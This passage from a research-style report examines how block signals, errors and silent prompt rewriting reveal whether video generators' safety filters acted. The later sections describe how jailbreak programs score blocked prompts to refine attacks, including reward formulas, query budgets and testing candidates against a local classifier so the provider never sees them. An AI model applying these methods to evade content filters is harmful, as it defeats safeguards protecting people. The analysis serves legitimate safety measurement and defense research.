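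Polling isn't always necessary. Runware's *Task Polling* describes webhooks, which automatically send a result as soon as it is ready. Google Cloud's *Generate videos from text prompts* describes a mode for Gemini Omni that keeps the connection open until the video is done. A streaming version also sends a message when each step starts and stops, including the model's "thought" step and the step that delivers the video.

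This is a little like the ChatGPT leak, except that Google documents it as a feature. Google's example covers a successful request, so it doesn't show which messages a user would receive after a block. If the stream stopped when a filter acted, the user could tell from the last message which stage the request had reached, without timing anything.

Video settings also complicate comparisons of response times. Veo 3.1 makes clips of 4, 6 or 8 seconds at several resolutions, and longer or sharper clips presumably take more time to generate. A time cutoff based on short, low-resolution clips might misclassify failed requests for longer ones.

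Finally, a request can fail quickly for reasons other than a filter. When a model's queue is full, Runware immediately rejects new requests and suggests when to try again. AWS notes that Nova Reel rejects a badly formed request, such as one with an image of the wrong size, as soon as it is submitted. Both companies give the reason in the response. If an app hid those reasons, its users would see the same quick failure whether the service was overloaded, the image was the wrong size or a filter had blocked the prompt.

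## How reliably a failed request shows that a filter acted

A full queue can make a request fail within a second, and a crash can make it fail after a minute, so a user who blames a filter will sometimes be wrong. The user can also make the opposite mistake and put a real block down to a technical fault. Whether a filter acted and whether the response looks like a block are separate facts, which combine in four ways:

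| Did a filter act? | Does it look like a block? | The user's conclusion | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | correct | an explicit refusal, or an empty output after a block |
| yes | no | missed block | an altered video, a message that blames something else, a notice that never arrives |
| no | yes | false alarm | an outage, a poor-quality video that the service discards, a broken safety check |
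| no | no | correct | a normal video, or a fault with a clear technical message |

A false alarm, where no filter stopped the request, differs from a false block, where a filter stopped a request that the policy allows.

How often a user makes each mistake depends on what the user counts as a block. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often image generators refuse harmless prompts, and counted any failure to return an image, or a completely black image, as a refusal. A rule this broad catches nearly every block but also counts outages as blocks. Counting only explicit refusals avoids most false alarms but misses every block that the service doesn't label.

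The choice of rule can also distort published results. *VMDT* (2025), a benchmark for the trustworthiness of video models, calculates a bypass rate, the share of all prompts that are not refused. Suppose a filter lets 60 of 100 prompts through, but a server fault prevents 6 of those 60 from producing a video. A researcher who counts every missing video as a refusal will report a bypass rate of 54% instead of 60%, making the service look safer than it is.

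### Failures that look like blocks

The simplest cause of a false alarm is an outage. During one incident, OpenAI reported on its status page that Sora's video generation was failing in both the app and the API. Its first repairs helped, but error rates stayed high for a while. Someone who sent the lighthouse prompt then and got nothing back would have learned very little about the filters.

Failures that depend on the request are harder to recognize. For example, Runway may discard a video as poor quality because the input image has text or graphics laid over it. Developers can retry the request, but Runway warns that it probably won't succeed. If an app hid the error code, its users would see the same image fail repeatedly and might reasonably suspect a filter.

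Sometimes the safety check itself fails, and Runway also reports this with its own code. The function F(P) from the attack research has no value in this case because no filter returned a result. A researcher who records only "video" or "no video" would still count it as a block.

Even an explicit refusal can be partly wrong. Runway warns that the code for rejected prompt text can appear on a job that has no prompt text. The warning covers only the last part of the code, which identifies the input as text. The rest, which indicates that moderation of an input caused the failure, is presumably more reliable.

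### Blocks that look like something else

*Veo 3.1 audio-safety false positives*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a user's animated historical scene that failed three times in a row. Each time, the job finished without an error but produced no video, and Google returned its ambiguous message about the audio, which could mean either a safety filter or a processing fault. The user removed more of the scene before each new attempt, but it still failed when only one man in an empty street was left.

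Google's sample code for Veo checks a field called "done" to see whether the video is ready. The field was true for all three of this user's jobs, so a program that checked only this field would have recorded them as successes.

The user is convinced that a safety filter caused the failures. Some evidence supports this, because the message arrived as a "filter reason" and a similar clip with the same character worked on the first attempt. But a fault in the audio processing triggered by this scene would look the same. According to the user, each failure also used up one of only ten requests allowed per day.

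The response code may not show whether a filter acted either. In *Veo 3.1 Fast*, another developer asked Google which code Veo returns when it blocks a prompt, a finished video or part of a video, because the documentation didn't explicitly cover these cases.

Some developers who relied on webhooks (automatic notices) instead of repeatedly checking a job's status (polling) got no message when OpenAI's Sora 2 blocked a job. In *Sora 2 API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one of them compared two failed jobs. The first reached 99% progress and had an empty error field, and its notice arrived. The second stopped at 0% with the code moderation_blocked, and no notice came. The explicit refusal was therefore visible only to someone who looked up the job.

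Others in the thread reported the same problem. One, vmstb, wrote that customers assumed the system was broken because there was no way to tell them about the block. Someone who seems to be from OpenAI replied and promised a fix.

The job that failed at 99% is harder to explain. It could have crashed, or the output filter could have blocked the video without the service recording the reason. Another user in the thread wrote that jobs sometimes stayed at 99% for a long time and then ended in an error or a moderation block, so both explanations are plausible.

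A missing notice is weak evidence of any kind of failure. *Sora Video api Webhooks Missing* quotes OpenAI's documentation, which states that every finished job sends a notice of completion or failure. But the developer who quoted it couldn't find those notices in the settings, so a missing notice could just mean that nobody had been able to turn them on. In *Dynamic webhooks not firing*, from July 2026, a developer using Google's Gemini Omni Flash described a video that the service completed without ever sending the notice.

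These individual reports are good evidence that such responses occur, but they don't reliably show how often, and outsiders can't check them against the companies' logs. In a list of threads on OpenAI's forum, the one about missing notices had 600 views, while one about Sora jobs that never left the "in_progress" state had 5,365. The comparison is rough because views measure interest, not the number of failures, but developers apparently had more trouble with stuck jobs than with unannounced blocks.

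### How much one empty output proves

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh these explanations. It starts with how common blocks are, and then adjusts for how likely each explanation makes the result that the user saw. If B means that a filter blocked the request and E means that the output was empty, then

P(B given E) = P(E given B) × P(B) / [P(E given B) × P(B) + P(E given not B) × P(not B)]

Suppose that a service blocks 8% of requests and always returns an empty output when it does. Another 3% of the remaining requests come back empty by accident. (These rates are invented.) The probability that an empty output means a block is

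0.08 / (0.08 + 0.92 × 0.03) ≈ 74%

Out of 10,000 requests, the filters block 800. Of the other 9,200, 276 fail by accident. So 800 of the 1,076 empty outputs are blocks.

Suppose that the user sends the same prompt again and gets a second empty output. If one accident doesn't change the chance of another, only about 8 of the 276 requests that failed by accident will fail twice. All 800 blocked requests will fail again if the filter always returns the same result for the same prompt. The probability of a block then rises to 800 out of 808, or 99%.

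The result depends heavily on how often the service blocks requests. If it blocked only 1% of them and everything else stayed the same, there would be a 25% chance that a block caused a single empty output.

Real services differ by much more than that, at least for text. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides questions inside stories, recorded how 600 attempts per language model ended. It separated blocks by the provider's content filter from transport failures, in which the exchange with the provider broke down:

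| Model | Blocks | Transport failures | Blocks as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 585 | 1 | 99.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 206 | 1 | 99.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 157 | 0% |

If all these failures had returned the same empty reply, a user who assumed a block would have been right nearly every time with Claude Fable 5.1 and wrong every time with Kimi K3. The division into blocks and transport failures presumably relies on what the providers returned, so a block disguised as a lost connection would be counted as a transport failure.

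### Failures that come in groups

The jump from 74% to 99% holds only if accidental failures are independent, which they aren't during an outage. If the servers are down, the second request will fail for the same reason as the first.

To see how much this matters, split the 3% of accidental failures into two parts. Suppose that the service is down 2% of the time and that every request fails while it is. The remaining failures are unrelated faults, which affect about 1% of requests when the service is up. One empty output still means a block with a probability of 74%. But if the user tries again a minute later, the chance of two accidental failures in a row is now about 2%, because nearly all of them happen during outages. With independent accidents it was 0.09%. The probability of a block after two empty outputs is

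0.08 / (0.08 + 0.92 × 0.0201) ≈ 81%

So the second failure adds only 7 percentage points instead of 25. A third or fourth attempt during the same outage would add almost nothing.

Partial outages can be even more misleading, because some requests still succeed and the service appears to work. If half of all unblocked requests are failing, there is only a 15% chance that a block caused any single empty output.

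After a prompt fails once, a different request that succeeds can be better evidence of a block than a second failure of the same prompt. Suppose the first prompt fails, and the user then sends the lighthouse prompt, which no filter would block, and gets a video. The service can't have been completely down, so the 2% for outages drops out and the probability that a filter blocked the first prompt rises to about 90%.

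Repeating a request can't distinguish a block from a fault that the request itself causes. If random faults were independent and happened 3% of the time, the Veo user's scene would have failed three times by chance in about 1 of 37,000 cases, so something in the request was almost certainly responsible. Both explanations in Google's message remain possible, because an audio fault caused by the scene would recur as reliably as a block.

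### Filters that change their answer

The calculation also assumed that a filter always treats the same prompt the same way. DALL·E 3 sometimes treated the same prompt differently. Villa and colleagues describe safety filters in general as often imperfect, non-deterministic and frequently updated.

Video users have reported similar experiences. In *Sora 2 Pro Moderation Block*, GunnarAndRiby wanted an intro for a homemade game starring a child's two stuffed animals, and three requests with nearly identical images produced two videos and one block. The small differences between the images could explain the different results, so this doesn't prove that the filter itself varied. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025), a study of what Sora users wrote about the service, includes a complaint that Sora had allowed something "yesterday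 but not today", but a rule change could just as well explain that.

Some filters refuse the same prompt consistently. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tested language and image models on tasks for designing interactive stories. Claude Fable 5 repeatedly refused four harmless creative prompts as "violative cyber content" over several attempts. Some of the other refusals in the benchmark disappeared when the researchers tried again.

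The clearest example of an inconsistent filter comes from text. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), language models play a guessing game based on encyclopedia articles. Kimi K3's filter let one prompt through twice, then blocked it ten times in a row. If the filter had a fixed chance of blocking that prompt each time, the two passes would be equally likely to fall anywhere among the twelve requests, and the chance of both coming first would be 1 in 66. This hints that the filter's behavior changed over time or differed between servers, though twelve requests are too few to be sure.

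The researchers responded by treating the two answers differently. They accepted any block immediately, but accepted a pass only after three in a row. The reasoning is easy to reproduce. Suppose that a filter blocks a certain prompt on 60% of attempts. One pass is then unremarkable, since it happens 40% of the time. A user who at first thinks it equally likely that the filter blocks the prompt 60% of the time or never would, after one pass, still give the first possibility a probability of

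0.4 / (0.4 + 1) ≈ 29%

After three passes it falls to 6%. A single confirmed block rules out the possibility that the filter never blocks the prompt. But if the filter's behavior changes over hours or days, three passes within a minute are weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

Estimating the block rate takes many more attempts. If a filter blocks 6 out of 10 identical requests, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 31% to 83%, assuming the user can recognize every block.

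Inconsistent filters also make it harder to rule out a block by retrying the request and attributing the first failure to a glitch if the retry succeeds. This method is sound if the filter is perfectly consistent. But suppose the filter blocks each problematic prompt on only 60% of attempts and blocks 8% of all requests, while 3% of the requests it doesn't block fail independently by accident. If a request fails and the retry succeeds, there is a 55% chance that the filter blocked the first attempt.

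### What a block reveals about the prompt

Even if a user is certain that a filter acted, the prompt may have been harmless. In *Sora moderation is kind of absurd*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reported that Sora 2 had blocked a prompt about a cat playing the piano, which was a sample from OpenAI's API materials. Another reported being unable to animate a picture of a couple seen only from behind. These are individual reports, and in the second case the service may have been correctly applying a strict rule about images of people.

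OpenAI published error rates for Sora 2 when it released the model in September 2025. Its testers had collected thousands of prompts designed to get around the rules. OpenAI ran these prompts through a version of the model that didn't refuse anything, graded the videos, and measured the share of unsafe videos its filters caught and the share of benign ones they let through. The last column below is calculated from those two figures and an invented assumption that 2% of requests break the policy in the category concerned.

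| Category | Unsafe content caught | Benign content passed | Deserved blocks, if 2% of requests break the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% | 34% |
| Sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% | 46% |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% | 27% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% | 39% |
| Political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% | 59% |
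| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% | 69% |

In the case of violence, for example, 200 out of 10,000 requests break the policy, and the filters catch about 190 of them. The filters also block 3% of the 9,800 requests that follow the policy, which is 294. So only 190 of the 484 blocks, or 39%, are correct. The share is this low, even though the filters make few mistakes per request, because 49 times as many requests follow the policy as break it.

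The self-harm filter caught the largest share of unsafe content but had the lowest share of correct blocks, because it also blocked more benign content than any other filter. When violations are rare, a small change in the rate of false blocks affects the share of correct blocks far more than a small change in the share of unsafe videos caught.

But if someone deliberately tests the limits and half of their prompts break the policy on violence, 97% of the blocks are correct. A refusal is therefore strong evidence that an attacker's prompt broke the policy, but weak evidence that an ordinary customer's did.

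OpenAI's figures probably overstate the problem of wrongful blocks for ordinary customers. The benign videos in its test seem to have come from the same collection of adversarial prompts, so many of them may have been close to breaking the rules. A filter that wrongly blocks 3% of those videos might wrongly block far fewer everyday requests. If it wrongly blocked only 0.5% of everyday requests, then 80% of its blocks for violence would be correct. The test covered only the check on the finished video, so it doesn't measure how often Sora 2 wrongly blocked a prompt before generation.

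With both sources of doubt combined, only about a quarter of all empty outputs would come from requests that break the policy. This estimate uses OpenAI's rates for violence, the hypothetical 2% and the 3% of accidental failures from earlier.

### Measurements from 2026

OpenAI's table describes a service that has since closed, and no comparable figures seem to exist for a video service in 2026. Several benchmarks did record refusals along the way. The largest set comes from Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICAT*, who tested whether video models can predict accidents. Each of their 909 test cases combines a picture of a robot in a home, laboratory or factory with an instruction to do something risky, such as dropping frozen food into hot oil. They needed eight videos per case from each system, and kept sending requests until they had them:

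| Service | Requests | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 12,538 | 5,266 | 42.0% |
| Veo 3.1 | 7,428 | 156 | 2.1% |
| Wan2.5 | 7,353 | 81 | 1.1% |

The gap between Sora 2 and the other two services is large, even though all three started from the same pictures and instructions. But the method exaggerates it, because cases that are blocked more often add more requests to the total. A case that the filter never blocks needs 8 requests, while one that it blocks 90% of the time needs 80 on average. If one case in ten were blocked 90% of the time and the rest were never blocked, the refusal rate over all requests would be 47%, although the average chance of a block per case would be only 9%. Lai and colleagues also reworded 214 of the cases for Sora 2 after refusals, so the services didn't receive identical prompts throughout.

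Many of these refusals may have been false blocks, because the instructions describe an action but not the accident that would follow. But Lai and colleagues didn't check the refusals against the services' policies, so the 42% isn't a false-block rate.

The rate may also include technical failures. For each service, the returned videos and the refusals add up exactly to the number of requests, so none of the more than 27,000 requests to three commercial services was recorded as a technical failure. Perhaps none occurred, or Lai and colleagues left them out. If they instead recorded every missing video as a refusal, some of the 5,266 recorded refusals were not refusals.

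*RoboTrustBench* (2026), which also tests video models on robot tasks, got no video from Veo 3.1 Fast in three cases. The cause is less doubtful here, because the paper reproduces the message from one case, which refers to Google's "guardrails related to third-party content". The benchmark left all three cases out of its scores. Three cases are too few for an estimate, and they can't be classed as false blocks without a comparison with Google's policy.

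Measuring how often a filter blocks harmless prompts requires a set of prompts that have been checked to be harmless. Cheng and colleagues built such a set for image generators, using prompts that sound risky but are harmless. People checked a sample and found that, in every category, more than 92% of the prompts that the automatic check had labeled benign were benign. Google's Imagen 3 refused 36% of the prompts that touched on individual privacy. DALL·E 3 refused 7.5% of them through the API and 88% through ChatGPT. These rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because Cheng and colleagues chose prompts that were likely to provoke a refusal. But the difference between the two versions of DALL·E 3 suggests that a false-block rate measured through a developer API can be badly wrong for people who use the same model in an app.

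## When a filter changes the video instead of refusing

A safety filter can rewrite the prompt, weaken one of its ideas during generation, or edit the finished video. A *silent alteration* is such a change made without notifying the user. Because the user still receives a video, they will naturally assume that no filter acted.

The function F(P) can't represent such a change, because it is 0 for every video that arrives. A fuller description needs three outcomes:

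| Outcome | What the user receives | F(P) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | no video | 1 |
| Delivered after silent alteration | a video that differs from what the prompt would have produced | 0 |
| Delivered unaltered | the video that the model made from the original prompt | 0 |

Suppose a service gets 100 forbidden prompts. It blocks 30, alters 50 so that their videos are harmless, and leaves 20 alone. An outsider who counts videos will find a bypass rate of 70%. But the attack success rate, the share of prompts that get through and also produce an unsafe video, can't be higher than 20%. In their attack research, Liu and colleagues describe systems as either blocking an unsafe prompt or revising it into safe content, and they count an attack as successful only if the video is unsafe.

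### Rewriting the prompt

The best evidence from a commercial service concerns images. Villa and colleagues measured how much milder harmful prompts became when DALL·E 3's language model revised them. They ran the original and revised texts through OpenAI's Moderation API, a separate service that scores a text from 0 to 1 in each of 11 categories of harm. They treated the 11 scores as a vector and used its length as the measure of toxicity, so the change is

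change = (‖M_R‖ − ‖M_O‖) / ‖M_O‖ × 100%

where M_O contains the scores of the original prompt and M_R those of the revised one. A prompt that scored 0.6 for violence, 0.8 for hate and 0 for everything else would have a toxicity of 1. If the revision halved both scores, the change would be −50%.

Villa and colleagues used 42 harmful English prompts, each with three opening instructions. DALL·E 3 accepted 33, and their toxicity fell by 64% on average. The median fall was 84%, so toxicity must have fallen much less for some prompts than for most. It isn't clear whether the 33 are out of 42 prompts (79%) or out of all 126 combinations of prompt and instruction (26%).

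The score measures the toxicity of the text, not of the image. In one published example, the revised prompt still described a malnourished child with visible injuries, but in gentler words and with a note about empathy. Its toxicity score was 98% lower, although the image could have been almost as disturbing.

DALL·E 3's API returned the revised prompt along with the image, so developers could see the change. The ChatGPT website made the same kind of change without notifying users.

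For video, the evidence comes from rewriters built by researchers. *T2VShield* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to explain what the prompt means and what its writer may intend, list the risky elements, rewrite the prompt without them and then check the new version. The system guides the rewriting with similar examples retrieved from a collection of 717 harmful and 143 harmless videos with descriptions. It also has an output filter that examines the video at several time scales and rejects it if any segment looks harmful.

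On the open-source model Open-Sora, 52.9% of 280 adversarial prompts produced harmful videos without T2VShield and 17.2% with it. On Kling, the rate fell from 75.5% to 9.1%. These figures combine the effects of rewriting and blocking, so they don't show how much silent rewriting achieved on its own.

Ordinary videos from Open-Sora were about as good as before. For 300 harmless prompts, the similarity between prompt and video rose from 0.158 to 0.163. The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which measures how much a set of videos differs statistically from real ones, fell from 639 to 635.

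A newer rewriter, *TrajShield* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026), tries to change less of the prompt. A video model may turn a harmless prompt into a harmful scene, for example by showing an argument that becomes a fight. TrajShield therefore uses a language model to predict the beginning, middle and end of the scene and rate the risk at each point. If no rating exceeds a threshold, the video model receives the original prompt. Otherwise, TrajShield rewrites the action from the first risky point onward, perhaps replacing the fight with a tense standoff, and keeps the characters, setting and style.

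In a test with 700 unsafe prompts, TrajShield reduced the share of harmful videos from 70.3% to 16.0% on Veo 3.1 and from 90.7% to 20.9% on Sora 2. With a simpler language-model rewriter, the share was 42.2% on Veo and 51.6% on Sora. On harmless prompts, the similarity between prompt and video stayed almost the same for Sora (0.715 before and 0.716 after) and fell slightly for Veo (from 0.717 to 0.701). Zou and colleagues added the rewriting step themselves, so the results don't show whether Google or OpenAI used anything similar.

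TrajShield itself never refuses a request, so every prompt returns a video unless one of the service's own filters blocks it. Someone who checks only whether a video arrives will count all of these prompts as passes, even though about four in five of the videos are harmless.

### Suppressing a concept during generation

A safety measure can also leave the words of the prompt alone and weaken a concept inside the model. An early method of this kind is SAFREE. Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, start with a list of words for an unwanted concept and convert them into embeddings. These define a subspace, which contains every direction that combinations of the embeddings can produce. SAFREE then leaves out one word of the prompt at a time and measures how far the rest is from that subspace:

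d = ‖(I − P_C) p̄‖

Here p̄ is the average embedding of the remaining words, and (I − P_C) removes the part of it that lies in the subspace. If the distance is large without a certain word, that word was probably moving the prompt toward the unwanted concept. SAFREE flags a word if the distance without it is more than 1% above the average for the other words. It then removes the unwanted part of that word's embedding, while keeping the result close enough to the rest of the prompt that the model can still use it.

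On the open-source model CogVideoX, SAFREE reduced the share of unsafe videos from 80% to 59% for violent prompts and from 76% to 30% for sexual ones. Yoon and colleagues measured SAFREE's effect on ordinary output only for images, and found that the match between prompt and image hardly changed.

SafeCA acts on cross-attention, the part of a video model that controls how strongly each word influences each part of the picture. Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCA*, first recorded typical attention values for harmless prompts. For each word of a new prompt, the method calculates

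z = (a − μ) / σ

where a is the attention to the word, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for harmless prompts. If z is above a threshold τ, SafeCA multiplies the word's influence by

G = exp(−0.7 × (z − τ))

A word that exceeds the threshold by 2 therefore keeps about a quarter of its influence. In a test with 280 adversarial prompts, SafeCA reduced the attack success rate from 54.3% to 23.9%. It added 0.1 seconds per video, compared with about 17 seconds for T2VShield. Users might therefore detect T2VShield from response times, but almost certainly not SafeCA.

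SafeCA probably changes many harmless videos too. One of its steps caps attention at 0.2 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. If those values follow a bell curve, about 42% of them are above the cap.

*SafeCA* also compares several defenses on harmless prompts. It uses SSIM, a measure of structural similarity between images that equals 1 if they are identical. The last column measures how much the picture changes over time, and lower values mean smoother video:

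| Defense | Harmful videos from Open-Sora | SSIM on harmless prompts | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 1 | 0.061 |
| Keyword list | 50.1% | 1 | 0.063 |
| T2VShield | 29.5% | 0.38 | 0.061 |
| SafeCA | 23.4% | 0.34 | 0.059 |
| SAFREE | 38.2% | 0.19 | 0.195 |

The keyword list only blocks prompts, so it doesn't change the videos it lets through. The other three defenses noticeably change the videos that harmless users get. This is compatible with T2VShield's good scores in its own paper, because average quality can stay the same while every individual video changes. A low SSIM doesn't necessarily mean a worse video, since the same lighthouse filmed from another angle would also score low. But SAFREE's videos were much less smooth. The comparison assumes that each pair of videos used the same seed, because random variation would otherwise lower the SSIM too.

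Other results disagree about how well these methods work. *SafeCA* reports that SAFREE reduced the attack success rate on CogVideo from 62.1% to 36.5%. *T2VShield*, which has the same lead author, found almost no effect on CogVideoX (55.6% before and 55.3% after). The attack success rate with T2VShield on Open-Sora was also much lower in its original paper (17.2%) than in the table (29.5%). The two papers may have used different prompt samples or model versions, so small differences between the defenses don't mean much.

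Suppressing a whole concept can also damage harmless scenes, since a knife that is alarming in a fight is normal in a kitchen. *From Concepts to Interactions* (November 2026) presents a method that targets harmful interactions between things instead of the things themselves. In image tests, the method depicted harmless interactions about as accurately as the original model did. It also reduced the share of unsafe frames from two video models, while the subjects stayed consistent.

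### Editing or replacing the result

A service could edit unsafe output instead of rejecting it. Much of the research on this concerns still images, which are easier to edit than video because nothing has to stay consistent from frame to frame. *ReVision* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to find unacceptable content in a finished image and replace it, for example by turning a celebrity into an unknown person. In a user study, this reduced how often participants could recognize the unacceptable content from 96% to 10%.

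Edits can also change harmless parts of the image. When Singh and colleagues tried an existing editing method, replacing one person also altered the person next to them. ReVision therefore limits each edit to a region around its target. *SafeEditor* (2025) describes a model that edits an unsafe image repeatedly until the image meets the safety requirements.

If the user supplies a picture with the prompt, a safety measure can edit that picture before generation. In tests on 100 unsafe requests, *ConceptGuard* (2025) found that 62% still produced harmful videos when the system edited only the picture, because the text still guided the model. Suppressing the risky concept in the text as well reduced the share to 10%.

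A system can also replace the video altogether. Liang, Liu and colleagues trained CogVideoX to produce a warning video in response to harmful prompts, which reduced the attack success rate from 55.6% to 0%. But the training made ordinary videos much worse. Their similarity to the prompt fell from 0.299 to 0.145, and their FVD rose from 475 to 1,268.

A video containing a message that the request was unsafe is an explicit refusal, but a script that checks only for a video file would count it as a success. A plausible but harmless decoy video would be much harder to recognize.

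### Judging the delivered video

An observer has to judge the video itself to learn whether it shows what the prompt described. The caption comparison that Liu and colleagues used is one way to automate this, but it measures how well the video matches the prompt, not whether the video is harmful. If a filter removed a weapon from a long street scene, the caption might still match most of the prompt. The caption can also leave out the detail that matters.

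Similarity scores from different studies may not be comparable either. *T2VShield* and *TrajShield* both used 300 harmless prompts from the same collection. CogVideoX scored about 0.30 in *T2VShield*, while Sora 2 scored about 0.72 in *TrajShield*. The gap may come partly from different ways of calculating the scores.

Many studies instead give frames from the video to a model and ask whether they are unsafe. *VideoEraser* (2025), which presents a method for erasing concepts from video models, has its judge give a score from 0% to 100%. The judge also receives the prompt but is told to base the score on the frames. Otherwise, an alarming prompt could presumably make a harmless video look worse than it is.

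Model judges make quite a few mistakes. For *VMDT*, two researchers checked a model judge's decisions and agreed with 83.4% and 87.6% of them. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used three newer models to judge videos with sound. All three models agreed on 62.29% of the videos, while three human experts all agreed on 96.26% of 32,592 videos. The models sometimes missed harm that came from the combination of sound and picture, so the paper used the experts' verdicts for its results.

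Model judges can also err in opposite directions. *Non-penetrating World Models* (2026) compares them with people on a test of physical errors in generated videos. People found violations in 44 of 269 videos. Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 40 of these but wrongly flagged about 11 other videos, while GPT-6 Astra caught about 36 and wrongly flagged about 3. Claude therefore overcounted violations and GPT-6 Astra undercounted them. The models may make different errors when judging safety, but a study's attack success rate could depend on which model it uses as a judge.

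False alarms matter most when few of the videos are unsafe. Suppose that a judge recognizes 90% of unsafe videos and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If 10% of the videos are unsafe, the judge will report

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5%

If a filter made every video safe, the model judge would still label 5% of them harmful. Some of the videos it labels harmful after a defense is applied may therefore be safe. This doesn't seem to be a large problem for TrajShield, because human annotators found 19.4% of the Sora 2 videos harmful, close to the judge's 20.9%.

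A judge that looks at each frame separately can also miss harm that comes from the order of events. In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) showed 110 people clips that had passed a simulated frame-by-frame filter. The participants would have blocked 70.6% of the clips, but only 16.0% after the researchers shuffled the frames. Shuffling doesn't change what any single frame shows, so most of the harm they saw must have come from the sequence. They would also have blocked 5.0% of harmless control clips, so their verdicts aren't perfect either.

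### Harmless videos that no filter has changed

Even a perfect judge can't determine why a video is harmless. Open-Sora has no safety filters, yet with no defense in place, 47% of the adversarial prompts in *T2VShield* produced videos that the judge rated safe. The model may have misinterpreted those prompts, been unable to show what they described, or happened to produce a mild version.

Cao and colleagues found that for 32% of the harmful ideas they tested, the verdict changed when they used a different seed. A mild clip after a violent one may therefore be due to chance, and is only weak evidence that a filter changed the video.

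T2VShield's results give a rough idea of how little a single video proves. Suppose that an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a service alters forbidden prompts. If it does, assume that 82.8% of the resulting videos are safe, as with T2VShield on Open-Sora. If it doesn't, 47.1% are. After one safe video, the probability of alteration is

0.828 / (0.828 + 0.471) ≈ 64%

One unsafe video would lower it to about 25%, because altered prompts sometimes produce unsafe videos too. Sending the same prompt again would provide more evidence, but less than an independent test would, since a model that renders a prompt incorrectly once will probably do so again.

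Researchers who generate several videos also have to be careful about which ones they count. Cao and colleagues searched for prompts that produced harmful clips and first scored each prompt on the seed they had used to select it. This gave an apparent success rate of 46.7%, but the rate for a single generation was only 7.5%, because the search had mostly found seeds that happened to produce harmful clips.

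The most direct test for silent alteration is to generate the video twice from the same seed, once with the safety measure on and once with it off. Researchers can do this with an open-source model, but users of a commercial service usually can't turn its safety measures off.

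## What an attacker gains from knowing that a prompt was blocked

Someone typing prompts by hand can reword a blocked prompt and try again. An attack program automates this, sometimes over many attempts. It proposes a prompt, sends it to the service, scores the response, and uses the score to choose the next prompt. Most early attempts may fail, so the program must score failures too, and it can use the block signal to do so.

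A harmless video is also a failure for the attacker, but probably because the prompt was too vague, rather than too obvious as with a block. A program that confused the two would often revise the prompt in the wrong direction, and one that treated a server fault as a block might drop a prompt that would have worked.

### From image generators to video

Yang and colleagues built this idea into SneakyPrompt, their 2023 attack on image generators. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward after each attempt and adjusts its behavior to earn more. If the filter let a prompt through, the reward was the similarity between the image and the original request. If the filter blocked it, the reward was negative:

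r = −q / (10Q)

Here q is the number of the current attempt and Q is the maximum, normally 60. The penalty for a block was less than 0.002 on the first attempt and 0.1 on the sixtieth. By comparison, the search could stop once an image reached a similarity of 0.26. Five blocks in a row also made the program widen its search, so blocks affected the range of the search as well as the score for each attempt. In ten published examples, the search took between 1 and 39 queries.

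In the 2025 video attack by Liu and colleagues, the block penalty is one part of each prompt's score, and lower scores are better:

L = 3F + R

As before, F is 1 for a block and 0 for a pass. R measures how far the prompt and the video depart from what the attacker originally wanted, and normally lies between 0 and 4.

*Jailbreaking the Text-to-Video Generative Models* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the work, reported that the same prompt sometimes produced an unsafe video and sometimes a safe one. The program therefore scores each new prompt together with five variants and averages the six results. A block adds 3 to a variant's or prompt's score, so each block raises the average by 0.5. Each response shows only whether a prompt was blocked, but the average roughly indicates how close the prompt is to the filter's limit. A service that keeps its filter's scores secret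 can still reveal similar information to anyone who sends six queries.

### The cost of each answer

The program runs for up to 20 rounds and scores six prompts in each, which makes

20 × 6 = 120

evaluations for every prompt the attacker starts with. This is a maximum, since the search can end early. Blocks by the input filter are the cheapest feedback an attacker can get, since they take little time and the provider may not charge for them.

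Video prices depend on the service, the length and the resolution. If each video cost $1, 120 evaluations for one prompt would cost up to $120. Liu and colleagues tested 700 prompts, which would mean up to 84,000 evaluations, or $84,000, for a single service. They acknowledge the extra queries as a limitation.

The attacker also has to wait for the videos. Google says Veo 3.1 takes between 11 seconds and 6 minutes per video, so making 120 videos one after another would take between 22 minutes and 12 hours. If the service let the attacker run all six prompts of a round at once, the total would be between about 4 minutes and 2 hours. The Veo user who was limited to ten requests a day would need 12 days.

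Most of these evaluations add fairly little to the attack's success rate. Liu and colleagues also ran the attack without the five variants, which should reduce the maximum from 120 evaluations to 20. The success rate fell by 3.5 to 6 percentage points, from 55.9% to 51.7% on Pika, from 43.0% to 37.9% on Luma, from 37.9% to 34.4% on Kling and from 67.1% to 61.1% on Open-Sora.

Later attacks need far fewer attempts. *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents SceneSplit, an attack that makes at most 15 attempts per prompt. On Veo 2, it needed an average of 5.54 attempts and 323 seconds, or about 58 seconds per attempt. At that speed, a full search with Liu and colleagues' settings would take almost two hours per prompt.

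Peng and colleagues report an average of 2.46 video queries per prompt on Veo 3.1. Their settings allow a maximum of about nine videos per prompt (up to three candidates in each of three stages), which is about 13 times lower than the maximum of 120.

An attacker can save queries by doing most of the prompt search on their own computer. They use Llama Guard 3, a freely available safety classifier, as a substitute for the service's input filter to check each candidate prompt, and send only the most promising ones to the video service. Most of the blocks that guide the search therefore come from a filter the attacker controls, and the provider never sees those attempts.

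### Success rates on video systems

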